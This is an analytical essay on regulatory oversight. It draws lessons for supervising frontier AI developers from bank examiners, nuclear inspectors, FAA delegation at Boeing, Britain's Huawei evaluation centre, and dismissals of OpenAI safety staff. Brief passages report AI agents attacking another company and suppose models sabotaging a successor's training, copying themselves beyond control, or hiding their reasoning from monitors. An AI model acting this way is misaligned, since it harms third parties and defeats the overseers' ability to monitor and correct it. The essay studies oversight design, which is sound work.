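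Inspectors may find few problems at a nuclear plant because the plant expects to be inspected, so a low count doesn't show that inspections are a waste of time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have tested whether its inspections were preventing problems by reducing them first at some plants, chosen at random, and comparing those plants with the rest. An AI regulator will face the same question within a few years of sending its first examiners into companies, and should plan a similar comparison before they start.

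### Examiner teams at large banks

Several agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the holding companies that own the biggest banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises most of the big banks themselves. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important holding companies. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

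A Fed team starts each year by ranking the bank's main risks and planning examinations. It then monitors the bank's regular reports, meets its managers, and looks closely at a few subjects, such as how the bank values a certain kind of loan. Other staff examine a single subject at several banks at once. Examiners record problems as "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". At the end of the year, the team uses its findings to rate the bank and write a letter to its board.

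The best evidence that this work changes behaviour is *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020). Examiners pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so the paper compares banks of similar size that rank differently within their districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is much stronger evidence than a survey, though it covers ordinary banking risks and is little guide to rare disasters.

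Even a large team of examiners can miss a great deal if it depends on the company to choose what it reads. In 2012 JPMorgan, where the OCC had 65 examiners, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that a London trader had bought and sold for the bank's own investment office. A Senate subcommittee reported the next year that the bank had left data about the trades out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had been slow to notice and follow up.

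### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people. His confidential report, which became public in 2011, put much of the blame on the New York Fed's culture. Examiners deferred to the banks and did not press their findings hard enough. One person told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened the criticism they did voice.

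The specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards included Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed said it dismissed her because of her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the court never decided whose account was right.

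Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public that September. In one, a senior Fed official called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, one of them worried that this might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future, and suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily a criticism.

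The recordings support Beim's description of the culture better than they support Segarra's explanation of her dismissal. They also show a weakness in Wills's argument that discretion encourages companies to share information. Examiners had a legal right to Goldman's documents, yet they behaved as if they needed its goodwill. A company can make its cooperation seem like a favour and get fewer awkward questions from examiners in return.

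### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, mainly by taking deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had seen many of the bank's problems before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. It had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but examiners issued no formal finding about this until November 2022. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's rating for governance and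 began preparing an agreement that would have required it to improve, but the agreement was still not ready when the bank failed seven months later.

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank moved to a more demanding supervisory programme as it grew, but the new team needed time to get to know the bank. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Barr attributed this partly to the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism. Barr had been in charge for eight months when the bank failed, so he was not a neutral judge of how to divide the blame.

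In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection was high but the chance of action was low. The number of findings may have made things worse, because a board can't tell from a list of 31 problems which one could destroy the bank. Silicon Valley Bank never had a resident team like JPMorgan's, but it isn't clear that a larger team would have finished the agreement sooner. The examiners would have needed an automatic measure, such as a limit on growth while serious findings remained open.

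### Soviet officers who could refuse the goods

The Soviet defence ministry stationed officers, known as military representatives, in the factories that made its weapons. They checked production, tested the finished goods, and accepted or rejected them. A factory needed their acceptance to collect payment.

Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison used formerly secret archives to study this system in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (2006). Soviet managers' careers depended mainly on how much they produced, and shortages were so common that most customers took whatever they could get. Factories therefore had an incentive to save effort by letting quality slip. Unlike most civilian buyers, the army had representatives who understood the product and could refuse it. They refused it often enough that factories had to correct defects or at least negotiate over them.

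The army usually had no other supplier, so if a representative rejected a batch of shells, it had fewer shells. The factory could exploit this by rushing deliveries at the end of the planning period, when everybody was desperate to meet the plan, or by appealing over the officer's head to more senior officials who wanted the weapons. Long-serving representatives could also come to depend on the factory for housing and other comforts. In practice, representatives used their power to reject goods to bargain over how many defects the army would tolerate.

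An AI examiner with the power to stop a release would find it easier to use that power in the commercial market, where customers can turn to another developer, than when the government itself needs the model. If the armed forces depend on one company's model, or the country's leaders believe they are in a race with China, officials will press the examiner to approve the model. A government that wants its examiners to block releases when necessary should avoid depending on a single supplier.

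### Capture and its remedies

Capture occurs when an inspector or regulator drifts towards serving the company it oversees. The legal scholar James Kwak distinguishes material capture, which works through rewards such as a future job, from cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the outlook of people they see every day and admire. Beim's interviews mostly describe cultural capture, which is harder to forbid.

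Some lenience has other causes. The inspectors at Davis-Besse did not understand what they saw, and the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank spent months building their case. Rotating staff more often would have made both problems worse.

Regulated companies can also capture an entire agency through its budget. Before the financial crisis, American banks could choose their federal regulator by changing their type of charter, and their fees went to the regulator they chose. Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which treated the bank leniently until it failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. Governments should charge AI developers for supervision but not let them choose their supervisor.

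**Rotation** brings in examiners who have no friends at the company and no past mistakes of their own to defend. The best evidence comes from restaurant inspections in Florida. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), Jin and Lee found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported roughly 13% to 18% more violations than one making a second visit. A nuclear reactor is much harder to learn than a restaurant, though. With two or more examiners at each company, a regulator can stagger their replacements so that a newcomer always works beside someone who knows the place. Rotation also burdens examiners' families. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, noted that the old rule required resident inspectors to move at least every seven years.

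**Cooling-off periods** stop officials from going straight to a company they have overseen. Since 2004, American law has made a bank's senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for that bank. Such moves carry real risks. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A former New York Fed examiner who joined Goldman Sachs in 2014 obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. Goldman paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties as a result. But there is much less evidence that the bans work. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks pay for expertise rather than for past favours. A long ban would also put off good recruits, who know what they could earn elsewhere.

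**Comparison across firms** means examining the same subject at several companies at once. An examiner used to one bank's habits may stop noticing that they are unusual, and a second team with data on seven other banks can point this out. The Fed began doing more of this after the financial crisis, through common stress tests and committees that review individual teams' work. The effect of these reviews is hard to separate from that of other reforms made at the time.

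**Outside review** has firmer support. State and federal agencies take turns examining many American state banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State officials seem to have worried more about the local economy. Alternating examinations expose a lenient examiner because the next agency gives a different rating.

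Reviewers need a written record to check. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the GAO examined the OCC's defences against capture. The OCC had rules on rotation and on jobs in the industry, but the GAO found weaknesses, including in how the OCC documented supervisory decisions. If nobody records why a criticism in an examiner's draft was left out of the final letter, a reviewer cannot tell whether the reason was good. Reviewers also need money, and the White House's 2027 budget would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by 24.2%, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

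### The case for examiners at AI companies

Supporters of examiners for AI call their model dedicated continuous supervision. It builds on the rights to information and the discretion that Wills describes. "Dedicated" means a team concentrates on one company and gets to know its systems, managers and habits. "Continuous" means the team constantly receives information through frequent reports, automated data and regular conversations, and also examines particular subjects more closely.

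One argument for government examiners is that a developer that knows exactly which figures it must report, and when, can improve those figures without becoming any safer. A supervisor who may ask for anything is harder to prepare for. AI companies are also complicated, and their situation can change within weeks. Wills points out that companies use some models only internally, and inspections tied to product launches would miss these. Such a model might sabotage its successor's training, copy itself outside the company's control, or be stolen by a spy.

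Teams like this are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents could cause severe harm and there are few companies to supervise. Only a few companies develop frontier AI for now. There is more disagreement about how much harm it could cause, but anyone who accepts that it could cause a catastrophe has little reason to object to paying a dozen officials.

The team need not be based at the company. An inspector has to be near a reactor to see a leaking valve, but supervisors can read nearly everything at a bank remotely, and in Britain they generally do not work at the banks. AI is more like banking in this respect. Examiners could read many records from their own offices: logs of what models did, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, results from versions without refusal training, and alerts from the company's monitoring systems. They would go to the company when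 they needed direct access to a model's internals. They would probably have little use for the company's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets.

A serious objection is that bankers and nuclear engineers have agreed measures of risk and AI developers do not. A nuclear inspector can refer to the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, but an AI examiner has no comparable number for the chance that a model escapes control. Supporters reply, correctly, that this favours discretion over fixed rules. But without agreed measures, the examiner has to rely heavily on the company's own experts to say what is normal, which makes cultural capture more likely.

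### The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint

The most detailed proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose August 2026 blueprint would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and wants a statute to replace this improvised control.

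Under the blueprint, private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government may decide whether the framework is good enough. A standing team modelled on the Fed's would examine the developer's practices, and a separate federal team would test its models. ARI would require examiners to rotate and would restrict their moves to and from jobs at developers. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

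Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes a year at a fictional company, Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners arrives a few weeks after Unicorn files its safety framework. They read its test results, its threshold assessments, and its records of who raised which concern with whom. They do not approve research or sit in on product decisions. Because the examiners are there every day, the one in charge notices when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and asks why.

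Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Testers then come from a national laboratory. Each specialises in a type of risk and tests for it at every developer, so they can compare companies as well as models. They get the version without safeguards and run tests Unicorn has never seen, in a government-controlled computing environment. They have 30 days, and if they find nothing, Unicorn may go ahead.

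In the story, the testers get further with hacking tasks than Unicorn's own staff did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. It agrees to test more thoroughly and add safeguards, and internal use of the model stops in the meantime. Later, the government makes the stronger testing method a minimum standard for everyone.

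Each quarter, examiners would also make their own estimate of how much of Unicorn's research is automated and compare it with the figure the company reports. A large difference would prompt questions. The comparison also tests the examiners with little extra work, since a team that always agrees with the company may be copying its numbers.

The proposal's own advocates wrote this fictional scenario, and Unicorn is unusually cooperative in it. But the design deals with the main failure at Silicon Valley Bank. Once the testers find that the model has crossed a threshold, Unicorn's own published rules require the pause, so officials don't need seven months to assemble a case for it. The separate testing team is also a good defence against capture, because its members have no daily relationship with the company and see what its rivals do.

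Two details of the scenario are worrying. The examiners are described as "guests, not overseers", which is close to the attitude Beim found in New York, and the dispute over hacking never becomes public. Some secrecy is sensible while a weakness is unfixed, but if findings stay secret permanently, outsiders cannot tell a careful examiner from a captured one. The regulator could publish each finding after a delay, with the technical details removed, and say how long the company took to fix it.

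How early examiners learn of an incident can depend on whether they can inspect the company's records themselves. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Examiners who only read OpenAI's internal reports would have learned of this no earlier than OpenAI did. To learn of it sooner, they would have needed direct access to the agents' logs, and software to search them.

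### Pay, secrets and cost

The NRC struggled to fill resident inspector posts even with a special pay scale, and the gap between government and industry pay is far wider in AI. ARI suggests using the hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which are more generous than the ordinary civil service's but would not match a leading developer's offers. The lower pay would matter most when hiring people to design tests. A good bank examiner or nuclear inspector could learn to spot a shortened evaluation or a missing approval, but designing a hacking test that the developer's own staff have not thought of takes rare skill. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on the people who design these tests.

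An AI regulator must also keep the staff it has. In 2026, a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, FedScoop reported. Many of those who left were senior experts. An AI regulator could lose its knowledge of a company even faster, because the company would want to hire the examiners who have it.

Examiners add to the number of people who can steal or leak secrets. They can reduce this risk by working with sensitive models on the company's premises and never removing a copy of the weights. A small team adds little risk at a company where many employees already have access. The central testing team is a more attractive target because its members learn the weaknesses of every leading model. Its comparisons of these models are useful, but it would be dangerous if they were stolen or leaked, so the team needs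 strict limits on what it stores and how much any one person can see.

Salaries would be a minor expense. ARI's fictional Unicorn is the twelfth company in the scheme, and a team of 10 to 12 people at each company would mean 120 to 144 examiners, slightly fewer than the NRC's resident inspectors. If each examiner cost $500,000 a year including overheads (an invented but generous figure), they would cost $60 million to $72 million in total. One team would cost at most $6 million, or 6% of the $100 million that the smallest covered developer spends on training. A team of ten working 1,800 hours each would put in 18,000 hours a year, about nine times what the routine inspection programme at a reactor site took before the recent cuts, by the NRC's count.

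Delay could cost far more, because forty-five days is a long time for a company that expects to replace its best model within months. The scenario also requires testing twice, before internal use and again before public release. Developers would have good reason to complain if the testers spent the first two weeks learning how the model works. A standing team can shorten the wait by following the model during training and telling the testers what to expect.

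## Company employees who act for the regulator

A government that cannot hire enough examiners can use the company's own engineers, an arrangement called delegation. The company employs a specialist, and the regulator either approves that person or supervises the company's choice. The specialist checks colleagues' work, and the specialist's signature counts as an official finding that the work meets the rules. Unlike an accountable executive, who answers for the company's decisions, delegated staff make decisions that would otherwise belong to the regulator.

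Delegation gives the regulator people who already understand the product, and the company pays them. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

### How the FAA delegates

A manufacturer of a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. It then writes certification plans. Each plan covers one part of the aircraft, such as the flight controls, and lists the tests and analyses that will show that the part complies. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to delegated staff. When an engineer finishes an analysis, a delegate who knows the subject reviews it and signs a statement of compliance. The FAA can ask to see the work that supports the statement, and it issues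 the final certificate itself.

For decades the FAA appointed these employees one by one, and they dealt directly with its engineers. A 2005 rule allowed the FAA to authorise a whole organisation instead, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Boeing then chose its own delegates, known as authorised representatives, and managed them through an internal office that the FAA audited. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. Many of the representatives also had regular engineering jobs with deadlines to meet.

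### What Boeing's representatives knew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first design could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor's reading. A faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

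The final report of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, gives the most detailed account of the representatives' part in this. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to this. In other cases a representative raised a concern inside Boeing but did not take it to the FAA when Boeing failed to change the design adequately.

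Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing, from fewer than a third of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. It eventually let Boeing's representatives approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the old figure of 0.6 degrees. The FAA's test pilots had heard about the stronger version of MCAS, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers had not.

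Delegation was not the only problem. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on whether an engine failure could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. A representative who had taken a concern to the FAA might also have been overruled.

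### Pressure from managers

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, which the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 also found signs of undue pressure. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million against Boeing over its 787 factory in South Carolina, partly because managers had allegedly pressured representatives who were inspecting aircraft.

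These surveys measure what people felt, so a representative who dislikes an ordinary deadline might call it undue pressure. But the second figure is damaging however the first is interpreted, because a regulator that depends on its delegates to report trouble needs them to feel safe doing it. The FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's representatives in 2021, after both crashes and a 20-month grounding, and about a third still described problems with their independence or their openness with the agency. The sample was small, but by then the representatives had good reason to expect better treatment.

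### The 2020 reform act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but tried to change the position of the company employees who act for the regulator.

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. The act requires the agency to assign its own safety advisers to work with the representatives, which restores the direct communication that existed before 2009. It also prohibits supervisors at companies that build airliners from interfering with a representative's official work. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with the official ones. The act extended the aviation whistleblower law to employees of aircraft manufacturers, who can now file retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor. The department can order the company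 to reinstate them.

The ban on interference works best against crude pressure, such as a shouted threat, because there are witnesses. A manager who gives a difficult representative a smaller pay rise each year is much harder to catch.

The expert panel that the act set up found this weakness. Its February 2024 report drew on more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. Boeing had by then reorganised how it managed its representatives, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also found that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns for fear of retaliation.

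A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the bolts that held it. Better certification of the design would not have prevented this production failure. Later in 2024, the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. By the FAA's account, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the aircraft did not comply. Such pressure therefore continued at least two years after the reform. It is somewhat encouraging that the representative had reached the right conclusion and that the agency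 found out. But the proposed fine was tiny for a company with revenue of more than $66 billion in 2024.

The FAA has more influence through its power to take work back. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks. Like the alternating examinations of American state banks, this arrangement should allow the two groups' results to be compared, and the difference investigated if Boeing staff reject far fewer aircraft than FAA inspectors do.

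### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain tried a different version with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The phone company BT had chosen Huawei as a major supplier in 2005, and officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on or disable British networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. The centre's engineers searched the source code of Huawei's products for weaknesses and reported their findings to Huawei and the British network operators.

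Huawei paid for the centre and employed its few dozen staff. All of them needed developed vetting, the high-level clearance that Britain requires for frequent access to top secret material. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to supply the staff. After a review, the national security adviser decided to leave the centre inside Huawei, where its engineers would have full access to the company's code and designers, but gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and recommended an oversight board.

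The board started work in 2014, and from 2016 its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive was the deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the network operators. Each year the board checked whether the centre had enough money and staff, had the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and then published a report. The audits raised no major concerns.

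| Report published | The board's verdict on risks to national security | Main technical findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | The centre was doing its job |
| 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Engineers could not yet prove that the code they read was the code in use |
| 2017 | Sufficiently mitigated | The same problem, still unsolved |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance | Shortcomings in Huawei's engineering, including poor control of outside software |
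| 2019 | Only limited assurance | Further serious defects, and no material progress on the previous year's |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance | A flaw of national significance, and continued poor coding |
| 2021 | Only limited assurance | Underlying problems with software quality unresolved |

The basic problem in the second and third rows was that engineers read source code, but a network runs the finished program that a computer builds from it. If the centre could not rebuild the program and get an identical copy, the operators might be installing software that did not match the code it had inspected.

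According to the 2019 report, the engineers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software for one type of mobile base station. The copies were in four different versions, and some were old and had publicly known weaknesses. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and replace every affected copy. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe the defects were caused by Chinese state interference. They looked like bad engineering, which an attacker from any country could exploit.

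### Whether Huawei repaired what the centre found

Huawei usually fixed individual flaws. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and the operators used the reports to protect their networks. The engineering habits that produced the flaws changed much less. In late 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion improving these habits, and told MPs this would take three to five years. The board called the sum an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

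According to the 2020 report, the centre had found flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment so serious that British operators took extraordinary measures to contain them. Huawei's narrow repair fixed those flaws but introduced another major one.

Neither the centre nor its board could block a product. In January 2020, after two damning reports had been published, the government still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. In July 2020 it banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered the removal of existing equipment by 2027. The trigger was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from the chips it had relied on, because the British authorities thought they could not vouch for equipment built from unfamiliar replacements. The years of critical reports made the ban easier to defend, but had not led to one by themselves.

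### Why the Huawei engineers could report openly

Pay alone cannot explain why the people who checked Boeing kept quiet while those who checked Huawei did not. Both companies paid their checkers, but the two arrangements differed in several other ways.

A Boeing representative's career depended on Boeing managers who wanted the aircraft certified. In Banbury, GCHQ helped choose the senior staff, and all the engineers needed a security clearance that only the British state could grant. The Banbury engineers' only job was to find flaws, so a long list of them was a sign of good work, whereas the same list was a problem for a Boeing engineer who was also responsible for part of the design.

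The Huawei centre sent its findings to the operators and to a board with a government chair, which then published reports. Suppressing a finding would have required several organisations with no interest in protecting Huawei to stay silent. At Boeing, by contrast, a concern might go no further than the representative's manager, and nobody outside the company would know about it.

The companies also had different incentives. Huawei could not sell in Britain without the government's trust, and interfering with the centre would have confirmed suspicions about the company. Boeing already had the FAA's trust, as the steady growth in delegation shows.

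A Boeing representative could hold up an aircraft by refusing to sign, but an engineer in Banbury had no power to hold up anything. Managers have little reason to pressure someone whose report changes nothing, so giving a company employee the power to block a product may also give the company a reason to pressure that employee. A regulator that grants this power without protecting the employee may get fewer honest findings.

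In the earlier inequality, *r* (the chance that the checker reports a shortfall) was low at Boeing, and *a* (the chance that someone with power acts on the report) was low at Huawei. If *r* rose to 1 in the invented example and *a* fell to 0.1, the expected loss would be $10 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of the safety practice. A developer that cared only about money would then let the checker report the shortfall and leave it unfixed.

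Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The centre's record also has a gap. The board was reassuring for three years before it became critical, though the bad engineering was surely there all along. The engineers may have needed that time to learn how to test the products, just as resident inspectors need time to learn a nuclear plant.

### Safety staff at AI developers

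AI developers employ people who do similar work, testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring what AI agents do inside the company, and dealing with outside evaluators. But no regulator approves these employees, their signatures have no legal effect, and the company can dismiss them like any other employee.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter from twenty House Democrats to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citing the New York Times, the letter alleges that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, a pressure that would have been familiar to Boeing's representatives.

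### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research jointly examine some of its internal records. METR is a nonprofit evaluator that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang.

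The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the events. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

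OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. A note from OpenAI's research leaders added that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

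Korbak and Balesni link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. In his post on X, Korbak said he believes the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think.

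Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the company within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI may have had a real leak. Model designs are so sensitive that even Anthropic, which promised METR's staff access much like an employee's, told its own staff not to share them with METR. Managers may also have used a leak inquiry as an excuse to remove people who had become awkward.

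The effect on other employees depends more on what they know than on what actually happened. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, that two of them dealt closely with outside investigators, and that nobody has explained which messages were forbidden. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that internal policies were still being written during the METR investigation, and they ask for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid of talking to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but a cautious employee would probably react that way.

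The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for sharing it. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers found the terms too restrictive.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who went on to write *Situational Awareness*, later said that the supposed leak was a document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

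### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only separate laws for particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing, such as the one that now covers aircraft manufacturers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* why this leaves AI staff exposed. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. The federal law that protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees.

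California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns about their company. They must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

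That last rule is valuable, since an employee can seldom prove what a manager was thinking. But Sayidali and colleagues object to the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which leaves out lesser dangers. The list of recipients is just as important for someone in Korbak's position. His warnings to managers about monitoring might qualify, but his conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. So the law does little for the employees an outside evaluator depends on most.

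The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, it would protect people who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. It was still pending in early November.

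The bill also deals with contracts that pay employees to stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues recall Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bill would stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. However, like SB 53, it protects disclosures to officials, Congress and the employee's own superiors, and does not mention private evaluators.

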